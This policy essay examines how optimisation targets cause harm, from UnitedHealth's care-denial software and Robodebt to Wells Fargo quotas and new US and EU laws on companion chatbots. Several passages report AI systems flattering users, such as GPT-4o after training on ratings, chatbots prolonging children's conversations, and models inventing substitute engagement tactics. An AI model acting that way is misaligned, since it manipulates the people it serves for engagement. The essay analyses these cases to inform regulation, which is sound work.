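In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge later reversed. It isn't the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

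KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.6% of all refusals. Appeals data alone can't show where the error rate fell between about 10%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and about 98%, if they were all wrong.

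A random sample of refusals can show how often insurers wrongly refuse care. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019, and found that about 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. If the rate was similar in 2023, most wrongful refusals led to a successful appeal, but hundreds of thousands of people that year were still wrongly refused care or had to appeal to get it. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of treatment, so it doesn't give an error rate for the nH Predict algorithm.

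In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. He also excused the families from completing Medicare's long appeals process before suing. The case moved on to discovery, in which the families can demand internal records. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had wrongly refused anyone care.

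For a system like this, an investigator should ask for the targets in staff appraisals, each prediction alongside the length of care the insurer paid for, and every case where staff overrode the software. Records of hospital readmissions and appeals, including how long each appeal took, would help show what happened to patients afterwards.

### Robodebt, a simple rule run by a government

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that this kind of harm can occur without a profit motive or a sophisticated model. The government budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings, then used a simple averaging rule from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The rule spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although their entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

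Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and might demand some of the benefits back. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, the student largely had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips several years old.

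The government dropped income averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

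Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and from 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on it. Instead of appealing, which would have taken the question to a court and made it public, the government dealt with each case separately and kept using the rule. A high rate of reversals therefore protects people only if the organisation has to fix the problem behind them.

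### Telling a harmful target from a real gain in efficiency

Shorter stays are often good for patients, most of whom would rather be at home. Nursing facilities that charge by the day also have a reason to keep people too long. Peter Huckfeldt and colleagues (2017) compared Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare patients recovering from strokes, heart failure and joint replacements. The Medicare Advantage patients received less post-hospital care, but were less likely to return to hospital and more likely to get home. Healthier people may choose Medicare Advantage, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every shorter stay harms the patient.

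To tell the two apart, an investigator should first ask who is harmed by an error. If an insurer ends care a week early, the patient may have to pay for that week or go home unable to cope. An organisation that loses money from its own mistakes has more reason to prevent them, though this isn't enough by itself. The insurance company Kerr described lost money when clerks overpaid claims, but didn't notice because it counted only complaints.

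A high rate of reversals among appealed cases is a warning, but a low number may mean only that people are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. A more informative check is to have qualified reviewers decide a random sample of cases again, including those that nobody appealed, without seeing the first decision. If the true error rate were 13%, a sample of 400 cases would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of it. An organisation that has a savings target but has never done such a check has no basis for saying that its savings came from efficiency.

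A company could go further and introduce the target in some regions before others, choosing the order at random. If stays became shorter while readmissions, deaths and the error rate in random reviews held steady, the target would probably be a real improvement. If those outcomes got worse, some of the saving would come from leaving patients and their families worse off.

The pattern of overrides can give an earlier warning. Before setting a target, a company can measure the usual gap between its software's predicted discharge dates and the dates when doctors judge patients ready to leave. Suppose it is four days. If, after the company introduces the target, staff start ending care within hours of the predicted date, they have probably stopped checking the predictions, because the software is unlikely to have improved so suddenly.

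## Deciding whether to regulate the incentive, the design or the harm

Governments can regulate a commercial incentive directly, as the United Kingdom did in 2012 when it stopped investment companies from paying commission to the advisers who recommended their products. Incentive rules like this one change what a company gains or is told to maximise. Design rules govern how it builds the product, and outcome rules address the harm that results. An incentive rule is most useful when the market won't correct the problem and the harm is hard to see or undo, but it is easy to evade if the incentive is hidden inside the company.

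### Whether the market will correct the problem

A company has good reason to fix a harmful product if its customers suffer the harm, notice it and can go elsewhere. Businesses that buy AI often meet all three conditions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will train the model further itself or pay the provider for a safer one.

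Tsoy models this pressure in a market where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but only the firms pay for them.

Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which helps that firm but not the industry. Suppose there are five firms, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, the firms then train to a level about 50% above the one that would maximise joint profit. This is still about 3% below the level that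 is best when consumers' gains from cheaper products are included. More rivals can make each product less safe, because a firm with fewer sales gains less from each improvement.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it keeps half the benefit, charges flat subscription fees, and has general training data with a relevance parameter of 0.5 for the firms' own tasks. It then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit, as long as the firms still do some training themselves. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety data, but each negotiates separately.

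Regulators have a reason to check the provider's model as well as the products built on it. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum standard for the provider can raise both safety and the industry's profit, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents also raise safety but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense.

These results depend on the firms paying for accidents. When naviHealth's software cut short a patient's care, the patient bore most of the cost. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes regulators enforce every rule perfectly, and doesn't count direct harm to consumers in the main measure of welfare.

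#### When lower prices reduce quality

Buyers also need to be able to judge what they are buying. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) point out that customers can't easily tell in advance how often a model will make things up. They cite DoNotPay, a company that falsely claimed its "robot lawyer" could replace human legal expertise.

In one economic model, two competing firms pay a provider to fine-tune its AI model on their specialised data. A government might strengthen price competition, for instance by making the firms show full prices upfront. Lower prices mean each firm earns less from the customers that a better product would attract, so it buys less fine-tuning. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which recovers some of the lost quality. Whether consumers gain overall depends on the cost of computing and of preparing data.

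Suppose price competition becomes twice as strong while the firms hardly compete on quality. The computing and data cost parameters are 0.21 and 0.22 in the low-cost case below, and 0.8 and 0.6 in the high-cost case.

| Costs | Price | Quality added by fine-tuning | Consumers' overall gain from the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −9% | −12% | −7% |
| High | −4.5% | −1% | +18% |

When fine-tuning is cheap, firms do a lot of it, so there is more quality to lose. A rule to lower prices could therefore start to harm consumers as computing gets cheaper. Stronger competition on quality always benefited consumers in the model, and a government might encourage it by banning exaggerated claims about AI products.

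However, quality in this model means whatever attracts buyers, so the market protects customers better from errors that annoy them than from faults they enjoy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering advice more highly, so competition on perceived quality could produce more flattery.

### Why a stronger reward can make things worse

When a metric does harm, a company may keep it and add another, such as a safety score alongside usage figures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why it can be better to weaken the original reward. The paper considers workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. For example, a teacher paid by test results may neglect pupils' curiosity, and a builder with a bonus for finishing on time may rush work the homeowner can't easily check.

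Suppose a product team divides its effort between raising return visits, which the company measures, and checking answers, which it doesn't. Let x be the effort on return visits and y the effort on checking. The team takes pride in both and will do some of each without a bonus, but the more it does of one, the more tiring the other becomes. Its cost of effort, less the satisfaction it gets from the work, might be:

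Cost = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 6x − 6y

If the company pays a bonus of r for each unit of x, the team increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

x + ½y − 6 = r

y + ½x − 6 = 0

Solving these gives x = 4 + 4r/3 and y = 4 − 2r/3. Each increase in the bonus therefore reduces the effort spent on checking. Suppose a unit of work on return visits is worth 1 and a unit of checking is worth 3.

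| Bonus for return visits | Effort on return visits | Effort on checking | Total value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

As the bonus rises from 0 to 6, effort on the measured task triples and the team works harder overall, but total value falls by a quarter. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, if the metric has no random error, the best bonus equals the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work times the strength of the competition between them. Here that is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so if a negative bonus isn't practical, the company should pay none. If checking were worth only 1, the best bonus would be ½.

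Suppose the company pays a bonus of 3, notices that checking has halved, and decides to reward checking too. If it can measure checking accurately, a bonus of 4 for checking would raise effort on it to about 7.3 and the total value to about 27. If it instead counts the answers that staff mark as checked, and ticking a box is easier than checking, the bonus produces more ticks and the total value stays at 14 or falls. Removing the first bonus would return the total value to 16 without any new measure.

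Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could do this by not giving its safety testers growth targets. Pay in fast-food chains also fits their theory. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. An owner who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, but a manager with a sales bonus might not.

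Weakening a reward works only if something else supports the unmeasured task. In the example, that is the team's pride in its work. A language model has no such pride, so what it does when a reward is weakened depends on its other reward signals and earlier training. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had kept sycophancy in check before the company added users' ratings. Giving those ratings less weight would help only if the primary signal still kept it in check.

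### Comparing the kinds of rule

A government could leave the reward alone and make the company pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between lawsuits after the harm and safety rules beforehand:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
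- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses most of these mathematically. Suppose, for example, that an accident would do $100 million of harm, and that a company that spends $x million on care has a 1/(1 + x) chance of causing one. The expected cost to society, in millions of dollars, is x + 100/(1 + x), which is lowest when the company spends $9 million, leaving a 10% chance of an accident.

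If there is only a one-in-four chance that victims would sue, the company expects an accident to cost it $25 million, so it spends $4 million on care and the chance of an accident is 20%. If the company also has only $36 million in assets, that expected cost falls to $9 million, so it spends $2 million on care and the chance of an accident rises to a third.

A safety rule avoids both problems, because the company must take the required care whether or not anyone sues. But a regulator who can't see each company's risk has to set the same standard for all of them. Suppose one company could do $36 million of harm and another $164 million. The best single standard would make each spend $9 million on care, although the first needs to spend only $5 million and the second nearly $12 million.

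Combining regulation with liability is often best. The threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to go beyond the required standard, so the regulator can set it lower. If the threat is too weak to push any company that far, liability adds nothing. Lawsuits also have a cost advantage, which Shavell (2012) attributes to courts examining a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. Courts can therefore look more closely than an inspector who has to visit every company.

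#### Rules on management

Rules made in advance can apply to a company's planning, its methods or its results (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). Rules on results work best when the regulator can measure the harm cheaply. Rules on methods suit an industry where companies work in much the same way and seldom change their technology. If neither condition holds, a regulator can require companies to plan how they will control the risk. This is often the case for AI companies, because their products differ and change quickly, and much of the harm is hard to measure.

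US meat and poultry plants work under such a rule. Each plant must identify the points where it can stop contamination, set a limit for each, and plan what to do when a limit is exceeded. A similar rule could require an AI company to list the metrics its teams pursue, the harm each metric might cause, and the test result that would make the company stop pursuing that metric.

The weakness of these rules is that a company can write a good plan and ignore it. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but Coglianese and Lazer note that the state doesn't require them to carry out the plan or let the public read it. Planning may still reveal savings that a firm would not otherwise have looked for, but it is less likely to make the firm stop optimising for a profitable metric.

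| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must be able to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive rule | ban staff bonuses for time spent | see payments, targets or reward signals | the company can switch to a related metric |
| Design rule | make chatbots remind users that they aren't human, as some US states do | identify the feature that needs changing | the rule may go out of date or not suit every product |
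| Outcome rule | award damages for wrongly refused care | detect the harm and trace its cause | it acts after the harm, and the company may avoid paying |
| Management rule | require a plan for testing each engagement metric | judge the plan and check that staff follow it | the company may treat it as paperwork |

### Choosing a rule

Shavell's conditions and the account of management rules lead to a short procedure. It starts with four questions about the harm:

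1. Can people outside the company see it?
2. Can they trace it to the product?
3. Would the company have to pay for it, and could it afford to?
4. Can money or a correction put it right?

If the answer to all four is yes, an outcome rule is probably enough, and it leaves the company free to find the cheapest remedy. A chatbot that books the wrong flight is a good example. If any answer is no, the regulator should consider acting earlier, and the choice then depends on the cause:

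- If one recognisable feature causes the harm, a design rule is the simplest choice.
- If a target causes harm through many features, or through new ones as the company removes the old, the regulator should restrict the target.
- If nobody yet knows the cause, a management rule can make the company investigate and keep records.

A single case can call for more than one kind of rule. In its lawsuit against Meta over harm to children, for example, New Mexico sought changes to the product as well as money.

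Outsiders can find naviHealth's wrongful refusals by reviewing a random sample, trace them through its records and make the insurer pay. But a frail patient who went home too early may never recover, so a regulator has reason to ban the target that kept stays within 1% of the software's prediction. Harm from flattering advice is hard to find, because the people it misleads tend to think the advice was good. No single design feature produces the flattery, which points towards a rule on how the company rewards approval.

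Answering these questions doesn't show whether any rule is worth its cost. The procedure also depends on regulators being able to enforce whatever they choose, and two cases from banking and financial advice show how difficult that can be.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, punished staff for harm that its own targets encouraged. It set quotas for branch staff to sell more products to existing customers, with a goal of eight per household. Some employees met their quotas by opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such conduct over roughly five years. It lowered some quotas during that time but did not abolish them.

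In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million on the bank. By then, a review for the bank had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees, which totalled roughly $2 million and averaged $24 per account. Many customers had therefore lost nothing or too little to notice, which made the harm hard to see from outside. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into conduct going back to 2002. It could afford to pay, but this penalty, the largest, came more than three years after the quotas ended.

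Wells Fargo abolished its sales quotas on 1 October 2016. That December, customers opened 40% fewer current accounts than a year earlier, though the scandal must explain part of the fall. A 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors gives better evidence. It found that as the quotas became harder to meet, misconduct increased and customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts. Both trends reversed after the bank lowered the quotas. The bank was also improving its controls by then, so the lower quotas may not explain the whole improvement.

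The Federal Reserve added an incentive rule of its own in 2018 by barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The limit lasted until 2025. It gave managers a reason to fix the bank's controls that a single fine would not have, because the bank lost more growth with each year of delay.

### The ban on commission for financial advisers

Financial advisers in the United Kingdom used to earn commission from the companies whose products they recommended. The regulator banned this for new investment advice from 31 December 2012, so advisers had to agree a charge with the client instead. This was a good case for acting early, judged by the four questions. A client may take decades to discover that a pension was a poor choice, can't easily tell bad advice from a bad market, and can't go back and save again. The incentive was also visible,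 because commission was a payment from one company to another.

Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the regulator in 2014, found that advisers were recommending fewer products that had paid high commission and more that had paid little or none. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission. The regulator had also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, which might have improved their advice anyway, but better training alone would not explain why charges fell by so much.

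The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later. A review by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the new regulator, found in 2016 that the share of firms asking clients for at least £100,000 to invest had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. People bought about two-thirds of investment products without advice, up from about 40% before the ban. The growth of online investing explains some of this increase, and some people had probably paid for commission-based advice they didn't need. Still, people with modest savings found it harder to get advice. A ban on chatbot advertising might similarly leave some people without a free service they value.

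The ban also left room for a similar incentive. Clients now paid the adviser, but when they asked whether to give up a pension with a guaranteed income and take a lump sum to invest instead, many advisers charged the full fee only if the client went ahead. Those advisers therefore earned more by recommending a transfer. The FCA's guidance was to start by assuming that a transfer would be unsuitable, but between 2015 and 2018, advisers recommended one to 69% of the people they advised. The FCA banned most charges that depended on the transfer going ahead in October 2020.

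The commission ban changed what advisers recommended, but the regulator had to act again eight years later on a related payment. AI regulators should expect to act again too, and more often, because a company can replace a metric much faster than an industry can change how it charges.

### Hidden objectives and new proxies

The strongest objection to incentive rules for AI is that regulators can't see what a company is optimising. Commission appears in contracts and bank records, but a reward signal may be one of dozens in a training run. A company forbidden to train for retention could train for "love" reactions instead, which at Meta correlated with retention. It could also leave retention out of training and release whichever version brought more people back. On this view, a regulator should test what the chatbot does and let the company optimise for whatever it likes.

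This is a good reason not to write a rule around one named metric. It is a weaker argument against rules on staff targets, bonuses and release decisions, because people discuss these in meetings and write them down. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update left enough evidence for reporters to reconstruct much of it without any legal powers. A regulator can also combine an incentive rule with a test for flattery, so that a company that changes its metric but keeps flattering people will fail the test.

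Regulators may also choose the wrong objective, or apply the right one at the wrong stage. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested a common way of making a model avoid the more serious kind of error. They trained image-recognition models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and counted a missed case as 99 times as serious as a false alarm. For one group of models, they built this weighting into training. They trained the other group normally and applied the weighting to its predictions afterwards.

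The models trained on the weighted measure averaged 0.805 on it over five runs, while those that received the weighting after training averaged 0.749, which is about 7% better because lower scores are better. Adding the weighting after training also gave better average scores for three other chest conditions and two sets of everyday images.

The researchers' explanation is that heavy weighting reduces what a model gains from learning. Suppose an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia. Under the 99-to-1 weighting, the model's best output is 99 × 0.1 / (99 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 92%. If the true chance is 50%, the best output is 99%. The two patients' risks are very different, but the outputs are nearly the same, so training does little to teach the model to tell them apart. With ordinary training, the best outputs would be 10% and 50%, and a hospital could then choose to investigate anyone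 above a low threshold.

The advantage was smaller in the final diagnoses than in the underlying predictions, and for two of the four chest conditions there was no difference on average. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show that rewarding a chatbot for safety would backfire. Autor and colleagues still found that models did better with the weighting in training than with no weighting. A regulator worried about missed pneumonia would be safer specifying how serious each error is, testing the final diagnoses against that standard, and letting the developer decide how to train the model.

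## Writing rules on what a system may be built to maximise

A legislature that wants to stop companies from training chatbots to prolong conversations can write the rule in five main ways. It can ban a feature, ban a purpose, ban the use of a metric in training, require a default setting or an alternative version, or make the company assess its own objective. The choice determines what a regulator has to prove and how easily a company can comply with the wording without changing its product much. Recent US state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, combine these approaches, and their strictest provisions protect only children.

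### Banning a feature

Washington State's law on companion chatbots takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep "manipulative engagement techniques" out of chats with minors, according to *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The version that the state's House of Representatives passed, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight such techniques, including prompting a child to come back for emotional support, acting lonely when the child tries to leave, and discouraging breaks.

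California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, has a similar list that applies from 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also covers claims to have a special understanding of the child and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

A regulator could enforce such a list with little evidence from inside the company. Testers could pose as a child, say goodnight to the chatbot in 200 scripted conversations and count the replies that encourage the child to keep talking. Because both laws require only reasonable measures, one such reply wouldn't prove a breach, though 40 of them might.

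A company could technically comply by switching to behaviour that isn't on the list. For instance, xAI instructed one of Grok's companions to revive stalled conversations with a question or a story. Doing this would prolong a chat with a child without clearly matching any of Washington's eight examples. Training can also produce a substitute that nobody planned. If training still rewards long conversations, a model that can no longer plead with users to stay will tend to learn the next most effective way to keep them talking.

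The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a general ban instead of a list. Article 25, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator therefore has to prove the effect on people's decisions. The article excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. It applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside it.

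### Banning a purpose

Whether a company breaks Oregon's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, depends partly on the company's motive. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with the chatbot.

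Enforcing this requires showing why the rewards existed. A memo setting a target for daily minutes would be good evidence, but a company could introduce the same rewards with a memo about building healthy habits. Nobody may have had the purpose at all, as may have been true of GPT-4o's flattery. If a chatbot learns to praise children because praise earns good ratings, a court would have to decide whether training on ratings counts as having that purpose.

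California's legislators considered a way round this problem in July 2026, when a draft of Adam's Law defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final law uses the wording about excessive praise instead, so regulators won't have to prove why a chatbot flatters. But that wording may miss a chatbot that calmly agrees with the user about everything, and Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone did not make such replies significantly less harmful.

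The EU's AI Act covers both aim and effect. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. However, a regulator must also show that the technique:

- appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision
- led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
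- caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that keeps someone talking for an extra half-hour each evening would rarely meet all these conditions.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that also focus on companies' aims. The draft would forbid companies from designing these services with the goal of inducing dependence or replacing social contact. It would also set requirements that are easier to check, such as reminding users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

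### Banning a metric as a training signal

A company would break a ban on a metric if that metric influenced training. To enforce the ban, the regulator would need the company's training records, but would not have to prove intent or harm. A company could get round the ban by training on a related metric, or by using the banned one only to choose which version to release.

None of these state laws directly bans a training metric, but Adam's Law comes close by restricting how companies use children's data. A company may use the personal information it gathers from a child's chats only for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child asked for, keeping users safe and complying with the law. Training a more engaging model seems to fall outside these purposes, though a company might argue that training is part of maintaining the service. It could also train on adults' conversations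 and give children the resulting model.

China's draft would require companies to get a user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. Users might agree without much thought, and their consent wouldn't limit what the company then trained the model to do.

### Requiring a default or an alternative

Regulators can check a default setting by opening the product. New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to both adults and children at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*.

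California's first such law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human at least every three hours. The law does not ban techniques for prolonging use. Most people would also never see a reminder that appears only every three hours, and even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues would rarely, if ever, have seen one.

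Adam's Law sets much tighter defaults for children:

- one hour in a single session
- two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions.

Only a parent can change these settings. The law requires companies to promote parental controls, and a company could use those promotions to encourage parents to lift the limits. The law bans manipulative design in the controls, which would help against the worst attempts to do this. A child can still spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then move to another's.

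Adam's Law may leave California with no required break reminders for known minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes that requirement from SB 243, along with other specific duties towards known minors. It delays most of its new duties until 1 July 2027 but not the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

A rule can instead require companies to offer an alternative version of a system. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This leaves the choice to users, but a company could comply with an alternative so dull or hard to find that few people choose it.

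### Requiring an assessment of the objective

Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, including those from their recommendation systems, every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

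This duty can help a regulator act quickly. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks, partly because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards, without the Commission having to prove that anyone was addicted.

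Judging whether an assessment is good enough takes longer. In February 2024, the Commission opened a separate case covering addictive design in TikTok's main app, and it took two years to reach a preliminary finding against the company.

A company's assessment can also leave out what its system is built to maximise. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, objects that the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, rely mainly on companies' own assessments, in which the company chooses the method and even defines the harmful behaviour. Adam's Law requires a summary of tests, including those for severe psychological harm, but doesn't explicitly require companies to list what they train their models to maximise. A company could therefore report few severe harms without mentioning that it rewards its model for long conversations. Legislators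 could close this gap by requiring companies to list every usage measure that influences training, the chatbot's instructions or the choice of which version to release.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | Main forms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion chatbot law | required notices | in force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | default reminders for known minors | in force since January 2026 |
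| Washington's HB 2225 | banned techniques for minors, required notices | from 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | banned purpose and techniques for minors | from 1 January 2027 |
| Adam's Law, California | banned behaviours, defaults, data limits, assessment | most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | banned deceptive design, alternative ranking, assessment | in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | banned manipulation, by aim or effect | in force since February 2025 |

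Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act will also apply from 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive and manipulative design across consumer services, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Any proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments, so the act does not yet bind anyone.

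### One rule in three wordings

Suppose a legislature wants to stop companies from training AI systems to hold people's attention for longer. It might consider these wordings:

1. A company must not use session length as a training signal.
2. A company must not train a system for the purpose of prolonging use.
3. A company must not reward a system in training, or choose it for release, because people spend more time with it, return more often or send more messages, unless a randomised trial shows that the extra use improves an outcome outside the product.

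| Wording | Tutoring app | Companion app | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metric | can't reward longer practice, even if pupils learn more | can reward return visits instead | can't reward finishing sooner |
| 2. Purpose | can say that its purpose is learning | can say that its purpose is comfort | can reward finishing sooner |
| 3. Metric with a test | can reward practice if it improves, say, exam results | must show, say, that extra use makes people less lonely | can reward finishing sooner, but must justify rewarding extra messages |

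The first wording is the easiest to enforce, but it prevents some useful training. A company that wants its coding assistant to waste less of a programmer's time needs to measure that time. The second wording avoids this problem but requires proof of what managers intended. The third is the best because it applies to increases in use, covers release decisions and lets a company keep a metric that works in users' interests.

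The third wording, though, would work almost as a ban on engagement rewards for companion chatbots. Trials of these products have mostly found small or mixed effects, so few companies could show a benefit. A near-ban may be reasonable for children. For adults, it would mean that the company rather than the user bears the consequences when the evidence is uncertain. Small companies might also struggle to recruit enough trial participants to detect a small effect.

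No wording can cover every proxy. A ban on any measure that predicts return visits would cover substitutes such as "love" reactions, but it might also cover ratings of helpfulness, because people return to helpful products. A ban on measures chosen because they predict return visits would again require proof of why a company chose them. None of the three wordings would stop a coding assistant from using extra tokens to raise a customer's bill, because the model can do that without taking more of anyone's time.

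### Can a better objective fix the problem?

Legislators could require companies to reward user welfare alongside engagement. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this would not be enough. The paper is mainly about social media, and its argument has three steps:

1. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from those reactions.
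2. What the system shows people changes what they do, and their behaviour then becomes its new training data. Small differences grow as this loop repeats.
3. Across millions of people, the loops produce effects that no single user chose, such as political hostility and a distorted sense of what others think.

On this account, more data, more accurate predictions and more transparency don't solve the problem. Lerman concludes that adding terms for stable preferences and a diversity of views to an engagement objective can't protect either, because the feedback loop wears both down. Protecting them would require limits on the loop.

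Lerman's best evidence for the second step is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical settings, and quality was a poor guide to popularity. Ranking by downloads was enough to produce these results without personalisation.

An invented example shows how a loop can overwhelm an added term. Suppose a companion app retrains every month on recent conversations, and x is the percentage of its replies that flatter. Above a tipping point of 20%, flattery makes users want more of it, so retraining increases it:

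Next month's x = x + ½(x − 20)

The share rises from 24% to 26%, 29%, 33.5% and about 40% over four months. If a welfare term in the objective subtracts one percentage point a month, the share still rises, to about 32% after four months. A term that subtracts three points a month moves the tipping point to 26%, and the share falls to about 16%. But if a new feature pushed the share up to 28%, it would start climbing again. A cap of 25% would hold in every case, provided that the company could measure flattery reliably.

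The example supports a weaker conclusion than Lerman's. An added term can work if it is large enough, but the company has to keep checking that it still is. *Functional Misalignment* proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test whether limits work better than added terms. Lerman also cites large field experiments in which re-ranking social media feeds modestly reduced polarisation without a substantial loss of engagement. These results suggest that changing the objective can do some good while the loop remains, although Lerman considers such interventions limited in scope.

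Lerman doesn't say what limits a law should set, but some of the rules in Adam's Law would weaken the loop. Turning off memory prevents a chatbot from using a child's earlier reactions to shape later conversations. The limits on children's data may keep those reactions out of training. These rules could matter more than the law's list of forbidden phrases, which doesn't affect the loop.

### Free-speech challenges in US courts

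Companies and their trade groups have challenged US laws on social media feeds under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to limit speech. If a court finds that a law doesn't single out speech for its content, the state only has to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

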